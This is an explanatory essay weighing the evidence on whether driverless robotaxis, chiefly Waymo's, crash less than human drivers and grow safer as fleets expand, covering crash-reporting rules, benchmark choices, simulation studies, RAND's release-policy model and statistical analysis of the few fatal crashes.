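# Whether self-driving cars become safer as they spread, and how they fare among human drivers

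## What driverless cars are and how their crashes are counted

A driverless car can drive without human supervision, using hardware and software that engineers call an automated driving system. So far, these systems are mainly used in robotaxis, which are ride-hailing cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and robotaxis now carry passengers in cities including San Francisco, Shenzhen and Dubai. We need crash rates to tell whether these cars crash less than human drivers do, and whether they crash less as their numbers grow. Those rates depend a good deal on what counts as a crash, because companies and police forces keep very different records.

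### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels by how much of the driving the system does. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the order under which companies report crashes.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
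|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates, but not both at once | Drives, with some help | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates in some circumstances | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | Does all of the driving in some circumstances | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
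| 4 | Does all of the driving within set conditions | Rides as a passenger, or is not in the car | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Does all of the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger | None exists yet |

Level 2 products, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), need a driver to supervise them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports that supervising is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. A Level 4 car avoids this risk because it has no supervisor, but that also means nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Its safety depends on the software and on the limits the company sets for it.

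Those limits, which engineers call the car's "operational design domain", are the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the company intends the system to drive. California makes manufacturers declare them. Since April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict them by area, road type, weather or hours of operation when a company breaks its rules, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies also narrow them by choice. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and let them back at the end of July, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

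A crash rate therefore describes driving only under the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's safety data page compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, in cities with little or no snow. The comparison is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways or during winter in Denver, where the company began carrying passengers in September.

### How the car drives, and when a human helps

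A typical robotaxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines their data, locates the car by comparing the result with a detailed stored map, and labels and tracks everything nearby that moves. It predicts several paths each of these road users could take over the next few seconds and estimates how likely each path is. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van, for example, may stop or may swing out around it. The planning software generates many possible paths for the car, rejects those that break traffic rules or pass too close to where somebody is likely to be, and selects the best of the rest. A controller turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second. If a fault prevents the system from continuing, it should stop the car in the safest place it can reach, a state engineers call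 a minimal risk condition. Companies differ in the sensors they use and in how much of this process a single neural network handles.

Sometimes the planner fails or finds no path that scores highly enough. The software can then request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question about the scene or suggests a path but does not steer. Hubbard's figures, from California's utilities regulator, show that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter.

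In remote driving, by contrast, a person works the steering and brakes over a data link. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study of robotaxi crashes by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), points out that the federal crash data use a single code for both. A fleet's crash rate measures cars and remote staff together, so it matters little for crash statistics whether a car that needs this kind of help is really autonomous, a question critics sometimes raise. But a good record at today's level of staffing would not automatically carry over to a fleet with far fewer helpers per car.

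### How far the cars have spread

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. It reached 14 cities at the start of September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas and 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg's estimates suggest that most of its cars are still in three: more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. San Antonio and Denver have a few dozen each (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

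The mileage has grown very quickly. Waymo's cars completed their first million driverless miles in January 2023. They had covered 171 million by the end of 2025, as Oh reported for Sherwood News, and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, by Waymo's count. That is an increase of nearly 4 million miles a week, which is a slight undercount because the total covers only five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) and leaves out newer cities such as Miami and Dallas. The company calls these "rider-only" miles, though Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard.

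Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller robotaxi services in the United States than Waymo does. By June 2026, thirty-six companies held California permits to test with a human at the wheel and six to test without one, according to the California State Assembly. But companies other than Waymo release few mileage figures or none, as Teoh and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot compare their fleets with Waymo's on the same basis.

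In China the best-documented fleet is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. In *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese-language account of Baidu's results, 杨 (2026) reports that the service was in 30 cities in October 2026 and had covered more than 390 million automated kilometres, including about 34 million in the third quarter, or roughly 1.6 million miles a week. These figures are for "autonomous" distance, a broader term than driverless, so they may include travel with a safety driver and are not exactly comparable with Waymo's. The 30 cities include some where the service is still testing. Apollo Go runs driverless commercial rides in Dubai, tests on public roads in London with Uber and Lyft, and tests driverless cars on Hong Kong's airport island. Waymo also plans to expand abroad, including to London and Tokyo, according to its February announcement of a $16 billion funding round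 (Waymo, 2026).

All of this is tiny compared with ordinary traffic. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or some 60 billion a week. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for about one mile in every 15,000, and everything its cars had driven without a human by June 2026 equals about 45 minutes of national driving. The local share is larger but still small. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, a ratio of about one to 4,400, and Waymo's mileage has multiplied since. The company reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If each car kept driving as much as now, a fleet of 20,000 would cover about one in every 3,000 miles driven in the US. Nobody has yet observed a city or country in which the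 automated share (the fraction of all miles that automated driving systems drive) is high.

### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required the companies named in its Standing General Order, currently 106, to report crashes. The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also includes impacts between other parties if the automated car allegedly contributed, for example by braking suddenly. Companies must report a crash only if the driving system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

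Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or leaves a vehicle in need of towing. They report less severe crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Makers of supervised systems don't have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they don't file monthly reports of minor damage.

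An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 changed the monthly category. Until then, damage of any amount was enough for a crash to qualify. Now the company must expect the damage to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle in the crash or was the one that struck something. The main effect, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, is that the record no longer includes crashes in which another driver bumps a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequence.

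NHTSA wanted fewer reports of stationary cars that another vehicle had nudged, because those reports had seldom helped it find defects. The change makes trends misleading, because reports per mile should fall after June 2025 even if no car drives any better, and the robotaxi will more often be the striking vehicle in the reports that remain. Crashes in which an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital are safer to compare across that date, because companies had to report them both before and after. Comparisons of minor injuries are less reliable. Waymo describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable, but the wording of the amended order does not require a report when another car lightly bumps a robotaxi and a passenger complains of a sore neck, unless someone goes to hospital. Waymo may well report such cases anyway.

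NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. According to the California State Assembly in June 2026, automated-vehicle companies had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA over the previous twelve months. Without the miles driven, that number cannot show whether the cars are safe or dangerous. Several bodies asked NHTSA to change the order, and the agency responded in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It regards the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and considers that compulsory mileage reporting would change the order's focus and add to its burden. NHTSA can still demand mileage when an investigation calls for it. This position is coherent for an agency whose job is to find faulty products, but it leaves the public dependent on what each company chooses to disclose.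 California's rules of April 2026, by contrast, require permit holders to report total miles travelled.

The reports have other weaknesses. Companies write them, often within days and based on allegations. NHTSA checks them against police files, news stories and complaints, but has declined to add outside verification. Companies may also ask to keep confidential the crash narrative and whether the car was within its operating conditions at the time.

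### What police files miss

No such rules apply to human drivers. Most data on their crashes come from police reports, and many crashes never reach the police because the damage is slight or the drivers fear higher insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property. Waymo uses these estimates, though its page gives the second figure as 60% in one place and nearly 70% in another. If the police record 100 injury crashes, the estimated true total is therefore 100 ÷ 0.68, or about 147. For damage-only crashes, the multiplier is at least 2.5.

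Waymo's early record shows that the definition of a crash can change the crash rate tenfold. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* lists 20 contacts in the company's first million driverless miles, including one with a plastic sign that the wind blew against a car. Only two of the 20 met the criteria of a federal database of human crashes, which includes a crash only if police recorded it and at least one vehicle needed towing.

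One way to close this gap is to raise the human figure. Waymo does this for injury crashes using the 32% estimate, but concedes that the estimate is national, that underreporting may vary between cities and that the correction has no simple margin of error. Teoh and colleagues instead lower the robotaxi figure. They started with 1,692 federal records for 2021 to 2024 and merged duplicates to reach 977 incidents. They then removed those on private land, those with the automation off and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, setting aside the cost of the car's exposed sensors, and judged that only 22% met that test. The method relies on judgement (two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case), and they call it unsustainable as the number of reports grows. A third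 option is to count only crashes so severe that few go unrecorded, such as those with airbag deployments, but this leaves far fewer cases to analyse.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A fair comparison also counts crashed vehicles per mile for both humans and robotaxis, rather than crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or half a crash and one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi covers 100 miles and collides with a human-driven car. The company counts only its own car and its own miles, so it records one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. That is the same rate as the human drivers', but anyone who compares it with their half a crash per 100 miles will conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often.

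Waymo's page, the source of this example, uses national data to show the size of the error. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that exactly matched human drivers would look almost 80% worse than them if compared with the first figure. The human benchmark for a fleet therefore has to be a rate of crashed vehicles. This rate ignores fault, so a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light counts the same as one that runs the light and crashes.

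Counting injured people per mile creates a different distortion, because the rate can fall as robotaxis spread even if no car drives more safely. Suppose every car crashes once per million miles, always with one other car, and each crash injures two people. While robotaxis are rare, nearly all of their crashes involve a human-driven car, so about two people are injured per million robotaxi miles. Once every car is a robotaxi, each crash involves two of them, so there is one crash for every two million robotaxi miles and the rate falls to one injured person per million miles.

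Rates of crashed vehicles avoid that problem but can miss crashes in which the driverless car made no contact. Police files do not list vehicles that were not touched, so Waymo leaves such crashes out of its own count to keep the comparison consistent. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the event can appear in the federal crash reports but not in the published crash rate.

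## The case that automation makes roads safer, and safer as it spreads

People who expect driverless cars to make roads safer usually start by arguing that software does not drink, text or fall asleep as human drivers do. Engineers can also program it never to speed, and the car's sensors cover every direction at once. When one car makes a mistake, the company can correct the software in every car, and a bigger fleet encounters more of the rare situations that reveal such mistakes. If all of this holds, the cars should start out safer than people and improve as they spread.

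Waymo's safety researchers hold some version of this view, as do some doctors and modellers at RAND, a US policy research institute. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter in May 2026, with 18 other clinicians as its first signatories. The signatories want governments to remove "unwarranted" barriers and every company to report standardised safety data. They object to efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. They rely on a study by Waymo employees, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles. Slotkin says that neither organiser has a financial interest in any company that makes the cars.

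Much of the doctors' case concerns the people who will die while self-driving cars are delayed. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, complains that people accept this while expecting machines to be flawless. He thinks that if Waymo's results hold as fleets grow, the effect on public health could rival that of seat belts or the decline in smoking. In an earlier *New York Times* essay, Slotkin compared the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to justify giving anyone a placebo. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, thought that essay sounded as if Waymo had paid for it.

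The comparison to a clinical trial is fair about the harm of delay, but it makes the data seem stronger than they are. A good trial assigns patients at random and has independent monitors who decide when to stop it. Nobody assigns trips at random to robotaxis and human drivers, and Waymo chooses where its cars operate.

### What the 94% figure means

For years, the usual evidence for replacing human drivers was the claim that 94% of US crashes "involve human error", as Waymo (2017) put it in the company's first safety report. Waymo added that its technology could save thousands of lives a year. The 94% figure comes from a federal survey summarised in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate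 reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings, such as a slick road, in another 2%, with the rest unknown.

A critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and NHTSA warns readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. Suppose a driver on a badly lit road notices a stalled truck too late. The critical reason would probably be the driver's late recognition, although better street lighting might also have prevented the crash. The investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they found mainly visible faults such as bad tyres. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticised organisations that repeat the 94% figure without NHTSA's warning.

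So the survey does not show that 94% of crashes would disappear without human drivers. Its breakdown of driver errors is more useful. About 41% were failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, and 11% were poor control of the car. Sleep and similar lapses made up 7%, and the other 8% were a mixture. Software can still make some of these errors, such as misjudging a gap, even though it cannot fall asleep.

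### One third of crashes, or nearly three quarters

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used the same survey to see which errors automation would remove. They sorted the drivers' contributions to each crash into five categories: perceiving, predicting, planning, executing a manoeuvre, and being incapacitated by drink, drugs, illness or sleep. They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but otherwise took the same risks as people.

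Self-driving cars that improved on human drivers only by perceiving hazards better and never being incapacitated would prevent about a third of crashes, according to the IIHS summary *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitated drivers for 10%. In the rest, someone had predicted, planned or reacted badly, and seeing the hazard sooner might not have been enough. The summary gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its system had trouble identifying her at first, and after identifying her, it still failed to predict that she would cross its path.

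The industry replied the same day. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition whose members included Waymo, Ford, Lyft and Daimler according to The Next Web (2020), objected that nobody was building cars to take the risks human drivers take. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) pointed out that companies can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study attributed 38% of crashes to such behaviour (23% to speeding and 15% to illegal manoeuvres, according to WRAL TechWire). PAVE added this to the 34% of crashes that better perception and sobriety would prevent, for a total of 72%.

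That sum is generous because it assumes that no crash falls into both groups, though a drunk driver may well also be speeding, and that every crash involving speeding would have been avoided at the legal speed. *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crashes* (Bellon, 2020) reported that PAVE itself called it "fundamentally speculative" to work out how many crashes the cars would avoid. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, thought even one third was too optimistic, because cameras, radar and lidar can all miss the same obstacle.

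The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different kinds of driving. IIHS was describing cars that drive like people with better eyesight, and its researchers agreed that cars which put safety ahead of speed would prevent more crashes. Waymo designs its cars not to exceed the speed limit, so PAVE's assumption describes them better. The institute's own 2026 finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers is also hard to reconcile with a ceiling of one third. But that finding doesn't confirm the 72%, because the old survey covered more serious crashes, in which somebody called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. Waymo's cars also share the road with human drivers, whereas IIHS had imagined a road without any.

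### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Waymo has also tested the argument on individual crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb that overlaps with the company's service area. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's movements from police files, without knowing who would use the results or why. The Waymo team left out crashes without usable records, roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and vehicles unlike its own, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks, leaving 72 crashes.

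The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, the person whose unexpected action set off the crash, for example by running a red light. In 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react. If the human had been speeding and the software kept to the limit, it would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The team therefore adjusted the starting point in the responder simulations so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted.

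In the initiator's role, the software avoided every crash and never needed to brake hard or swerve. It stopped at red lights, waited for adequate gaps and stayed in its lane. The 100% score is less surprising than it may sound, since a car that stops at red lights cannot cause a crash by running one. But it supports the first step of the argument for fatal crashes, which matter most, because every one of these deaths followed an action that the software, working as designed, would not have taken.

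The responder results are a harder test. The software avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%), 20 of them without any emergency manoeuvre. It avoided all ten crashes that a pedestrian initiated, nine of which involved someone crossing outside a crosswalk or against the light. In four more, where another vehicle turned left across its path, it made the crash less severe. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these, but only from 48% to 37% in another. The last three crashes were unchanged because someone hit the car from behind.

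These are a company's simulations of its own product, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. They mostly could not include surrounding traffic, such as a passing van that might hide a pedestrian. They simulated typical sensor performance and left out occasional bad readings. Police files leave speeds and positions uncertain, and some simulated crashes were avoided so narrowly that a small change could have made them happen. The simulations also cannot reveal crashes that the software would cause but human drivers would not.

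The comparison may also overstate the system's advantage, because the human responders were in the sample only because they had failed to avoid a fatal crash. Other drivers in their place might have done better. A follow-up study partly addresses this problem. Waymo (2022) reports that in simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, its system avoided more crashes and reduced the risk of injury further than a model of an unimpaired driver already looking at the danger. If that is right, the gain does not come only from removing drunk and distracted drivers, though the model of the attentive driver is also Waymo's.

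### Why the gain could outpace the number of cars

The Chandler results bear on the bolder claim that the first driverless cars bring more than their share of the benefit. In the NHPR radio interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin suggested that 30% adoption might reduce deaths by 40%, through "network effects" including cars that warn each other of hazards. He said that he was making up the numbers and that no one knows the complete answer.

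A simpler mechanism would do. A crash between two vehicles can be prevented by either of them, so a driverless car helps both when it replaces a driver who would have caused a crash and when it dodges somebody else's mistake. In Chandler, the other party was a motor vehicle in 26 of the responder simulations, and the software avoided 19 of those crashes, or 73%. Let *s* be the automated share, and suppose that vehicles meet at random and that driverless cars never initiate a crash. Then the fraction of two-vehicle fatal crashes that remains is

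(1 − *s*) × (1 − 0.73*s*).

At a share of 30% this is 0.70 × 0.78, or about 0.55, so there would be 45% fewer such crashes. Crashes that involve only one vehicle would fall by 30% at most, so the overall reduction would be somewhere in between. Slotkin's invented numbers are therefore not absurd, even if the cars never communicate with each other. But the calculation assumes that the simulations are accurate and that human drivers behave around robotaxis as they do around each other.

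### How a fleet learns

The claim that self-driving cars get safer as they spread depends on what happens after something goes wrong. A human driver who has a near miss may be more careful afterwards, but other drivers don't learn from it. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's engineers consider each collision the company observes, on the road or in crash databases, for inclusion in a library of thousands of test scenarios. They run new software on these scenarios and compare it with earlier versions. Once the company approves a release, it can put the same improvement in every car.

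Slotkin gives the example of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, which led the company to issue a recall, in this case a software update. Human drivers do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year, he told NPR, and a software update can't correct them. This is a real advantage of software when the update works, but if it fails, as has happened, every car still has the flaw.

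RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that the more miles self-driving cars travel, on different roads and in different weather, the more quickly their safety improves. This is plausible because many dangerous situations are rare, and a fleet usually has to drive many miles to meet them. If a situation arises at random once every *m* miles on average, a fleet that drives *N* miles has a chance of 1 − e^(−*N*/*m*) of meeting it at least once. Over Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles, that chance was about 93% for a situation that arises once in 100 million miles, but 24% for one that arises once in a billion. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet should meet the rarer one about once every five years. With 20,000 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's cars do now, it would do so about once a year.

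By the same arithmetic, crash rates should fall quickly at first and more slowly later, even if the learning works perfectly. Common problems show up early, and after engineers have fixed them, each further problem takes more miles to find. Some kinds of crash, such as a human driver rear-ending a stationary robotaxi, may hardly become less common at all.

The role of mileage is also easy to overstate. Meeting a rare event is useful only if somebody notices it, works out what went wrong and changes the software without making it worse elsewhere. Companies can also simulate events their cars have never met. By 2017 Waymo had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation, and the more a company can learn from simulation, the less its progress depends on the size of its fleet. On its safety page, Waymo argues only that checking real crash data against its release process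 builds confidence that new areas will see "similar" results, which is a weaker claim than saying results will improve.

### RAND's case for releasing the cars early

If cars do learn on the road, holding them back until they are excellent could cost lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, tried to estimate how many. They compared a policy of allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model adds up US road deaths year by year, given assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become. They ran it for 500 combinations of these assumptions. RAND's article sets out two of them:

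| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives than waiting in the short term under most of the 500 combinations. In the long term, waiting led to a comparable number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

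The result depends mostly on the assumption that cars released early keep improving. Ignoring changes in how much people drive, the share of deaths the cars prevent each year is roughly their share of miles multiplied by their safety advantage. If they drive 80% of miles, cars that are 90% safer would prevent about 72% of deaths (0.8 × 0.9), while cars that had stayed only 10% safer would prevent about 8%. If early release somehow kept the cars from improving much, waiting would save more lives in the long run.

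*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the model's documentation, says that the model does not predict how fast the cars improve and that users supply their own hypotheses. Once we assume that early release doesn't slow improvement, the main conclusion follows almost automatically. In any year, the early policy puts more of the cars on the road, and they are at least as good as under the late policy and always better than human drivers. Fleet learning makes the advantage larger, but the advantage exists without it. The agreement among 500 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they all share the assumption about early release, which matters most.

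That assumption is more believable for robotaxis than for the privately owned cars Kalra and Groves had in mind, since a company that owns its fleet can update every vehicle or take them all off the road. A harder problem is knowing when a car has become 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, far more than test fleets could drive before the cars went on sale. Regulators would therefore have to allow the cars on the road before anyone could be sure they met the threshold.

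Kalra thought self-driving cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, but did not recommend the 10% threshold outright. A crash caused by even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that halts the whole industry. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Groves worried that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". Kalra's husband was president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro at the time, but RAND states that he had no influence on the work.

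## The case that safety at scale has not been shown

The leading sceptics mainly object that companies want to put tens of thousands of robotaxis on the road before anyone has shown them to be safe enough. Few argue that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to be years before anyone knows how the statistics turn out at scale. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) collected similar doubts from other researchers, including Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre. Liu is "quite confident" that self-driving cars will eventually be much safer than people, but he doesn't have enough information to say that Waymo's are safer now.

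A study by IIHS, the insurers' institute, favours Waymo. But the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the present system of crash reports isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every person killed, so a small fleet could be much more dangerous than human drivers and still go years without killing anyone.

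In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5%, the threshold for 95% confidence, when *rN* reaches about 3, which statisticians call the rule of three. Setting *r* to the human rate gives 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles.

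Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* made the same calculation with rounder numbers when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. It arrived at 300 million miles, which would have taken about 20 years at that pace. The fleet has since grown enough to cover that distance in about a year and a half. By the end of June 2026 it had driven a total of 271.3 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure.

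But the rule of three applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. The required mileage therefore depends on how many fatal crashes have involved a Waymo, and whether each should count against the fleet.

### The fatal crashes that involved a Waymo

In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a Texas law firm's review of federal and police records, Reyes (2026) counts three fatal accidents up to the end of August 2026. Two happened before the end of June.

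The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them and a dog, and injuring seven other people. Shaban, a local television reporter, reported that it was the first fatal collision in the US to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. A Waymo spokesperson told NBC Bay Area that the company's car was empty and stopped in the line when the impact pushed another car into the back of it.

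The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo had slowed to 8 mph to turn right when a motorcyclist hit its left rear corner. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), another driver ran over the motorcyclist less than a second later and fled. Police later identified a suspect, but Reyes points out that a hit-and-run charge against that driver wouldn't explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

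The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. A man stepped into the road outside a crosswalk, and an SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that an empty Waymo coming the other way had detected the man from about 150 feet and had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph by the time he struck its left rear side. He died in hospital. Police said in a preliminary account that nobody was at fault.

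Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Waymo caused any of the three crashes, and it is very unlikely that one caused the San Francisco crash. Much of the detail about the other two comes from Waymo. But the human benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these three in Waymo's total.

### What two fatal crashes can show

Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a simple comparison between Waymo's fatal crash rate and the death rate for human drivers. When Zipper was writing, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or one every 64 million miles. That looks worse than the human rate of one death every 80 million miles.

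In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Kelsey Piper, whose wife works at Google, identified the flaw in this comparison. Raifman had counted deaths per mile for human drivers, but vehicles in fatal crashes per mile for Waymo. Piper calculated that human-driven vehicles nationally are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which made Waymo slightly safer by this measure. Koopman prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is then a third of a death in Tempe and a seventh in San Francisco, or just under half a death in total.

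Raifman's own method no longer shows human drivers to be safer either. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with the same two fatal crashes, or one per 136 million miles. The result reversed within months, which could have happened even if the cars hadn't changed. That is good evidence for what Raifman himself told Zipper, that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion.

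A local benchmark makes the comparison fairer. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or about one every 45 million miles. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

Luck could still explain the gap. If the true average is six, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* fatal crashes as e^(−6) × 6^*k* ÷ *k*!. The chance is about 0.25% for none, 1.5% for one and 4.5% for two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Adding the Dallas crash raises the figure to 15%, but this is harsh on Waymo, because that crash happened after the mileage count ended and in a city the count leaves out. If we also add the 35 million or so miles the fleet drove in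 July and August, the figure is about 10%.

The record suggests fewer deaths, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Two fatal crashes, where we would expect six from human drivers, are compatible with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more.

The estimate of six expected fatal crashes may also be wrong. The human figures include motorcycles, heavy trucks and fast main roads, whereas nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. People die less often in crashes on slow streets, so human drivers on Waymo's routes might have had fewer than six fatal crashes. But Waymo also drives a lot in dense districts, where crashes are more common. If the right number were four, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well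 as Waymo about 24% of the time.

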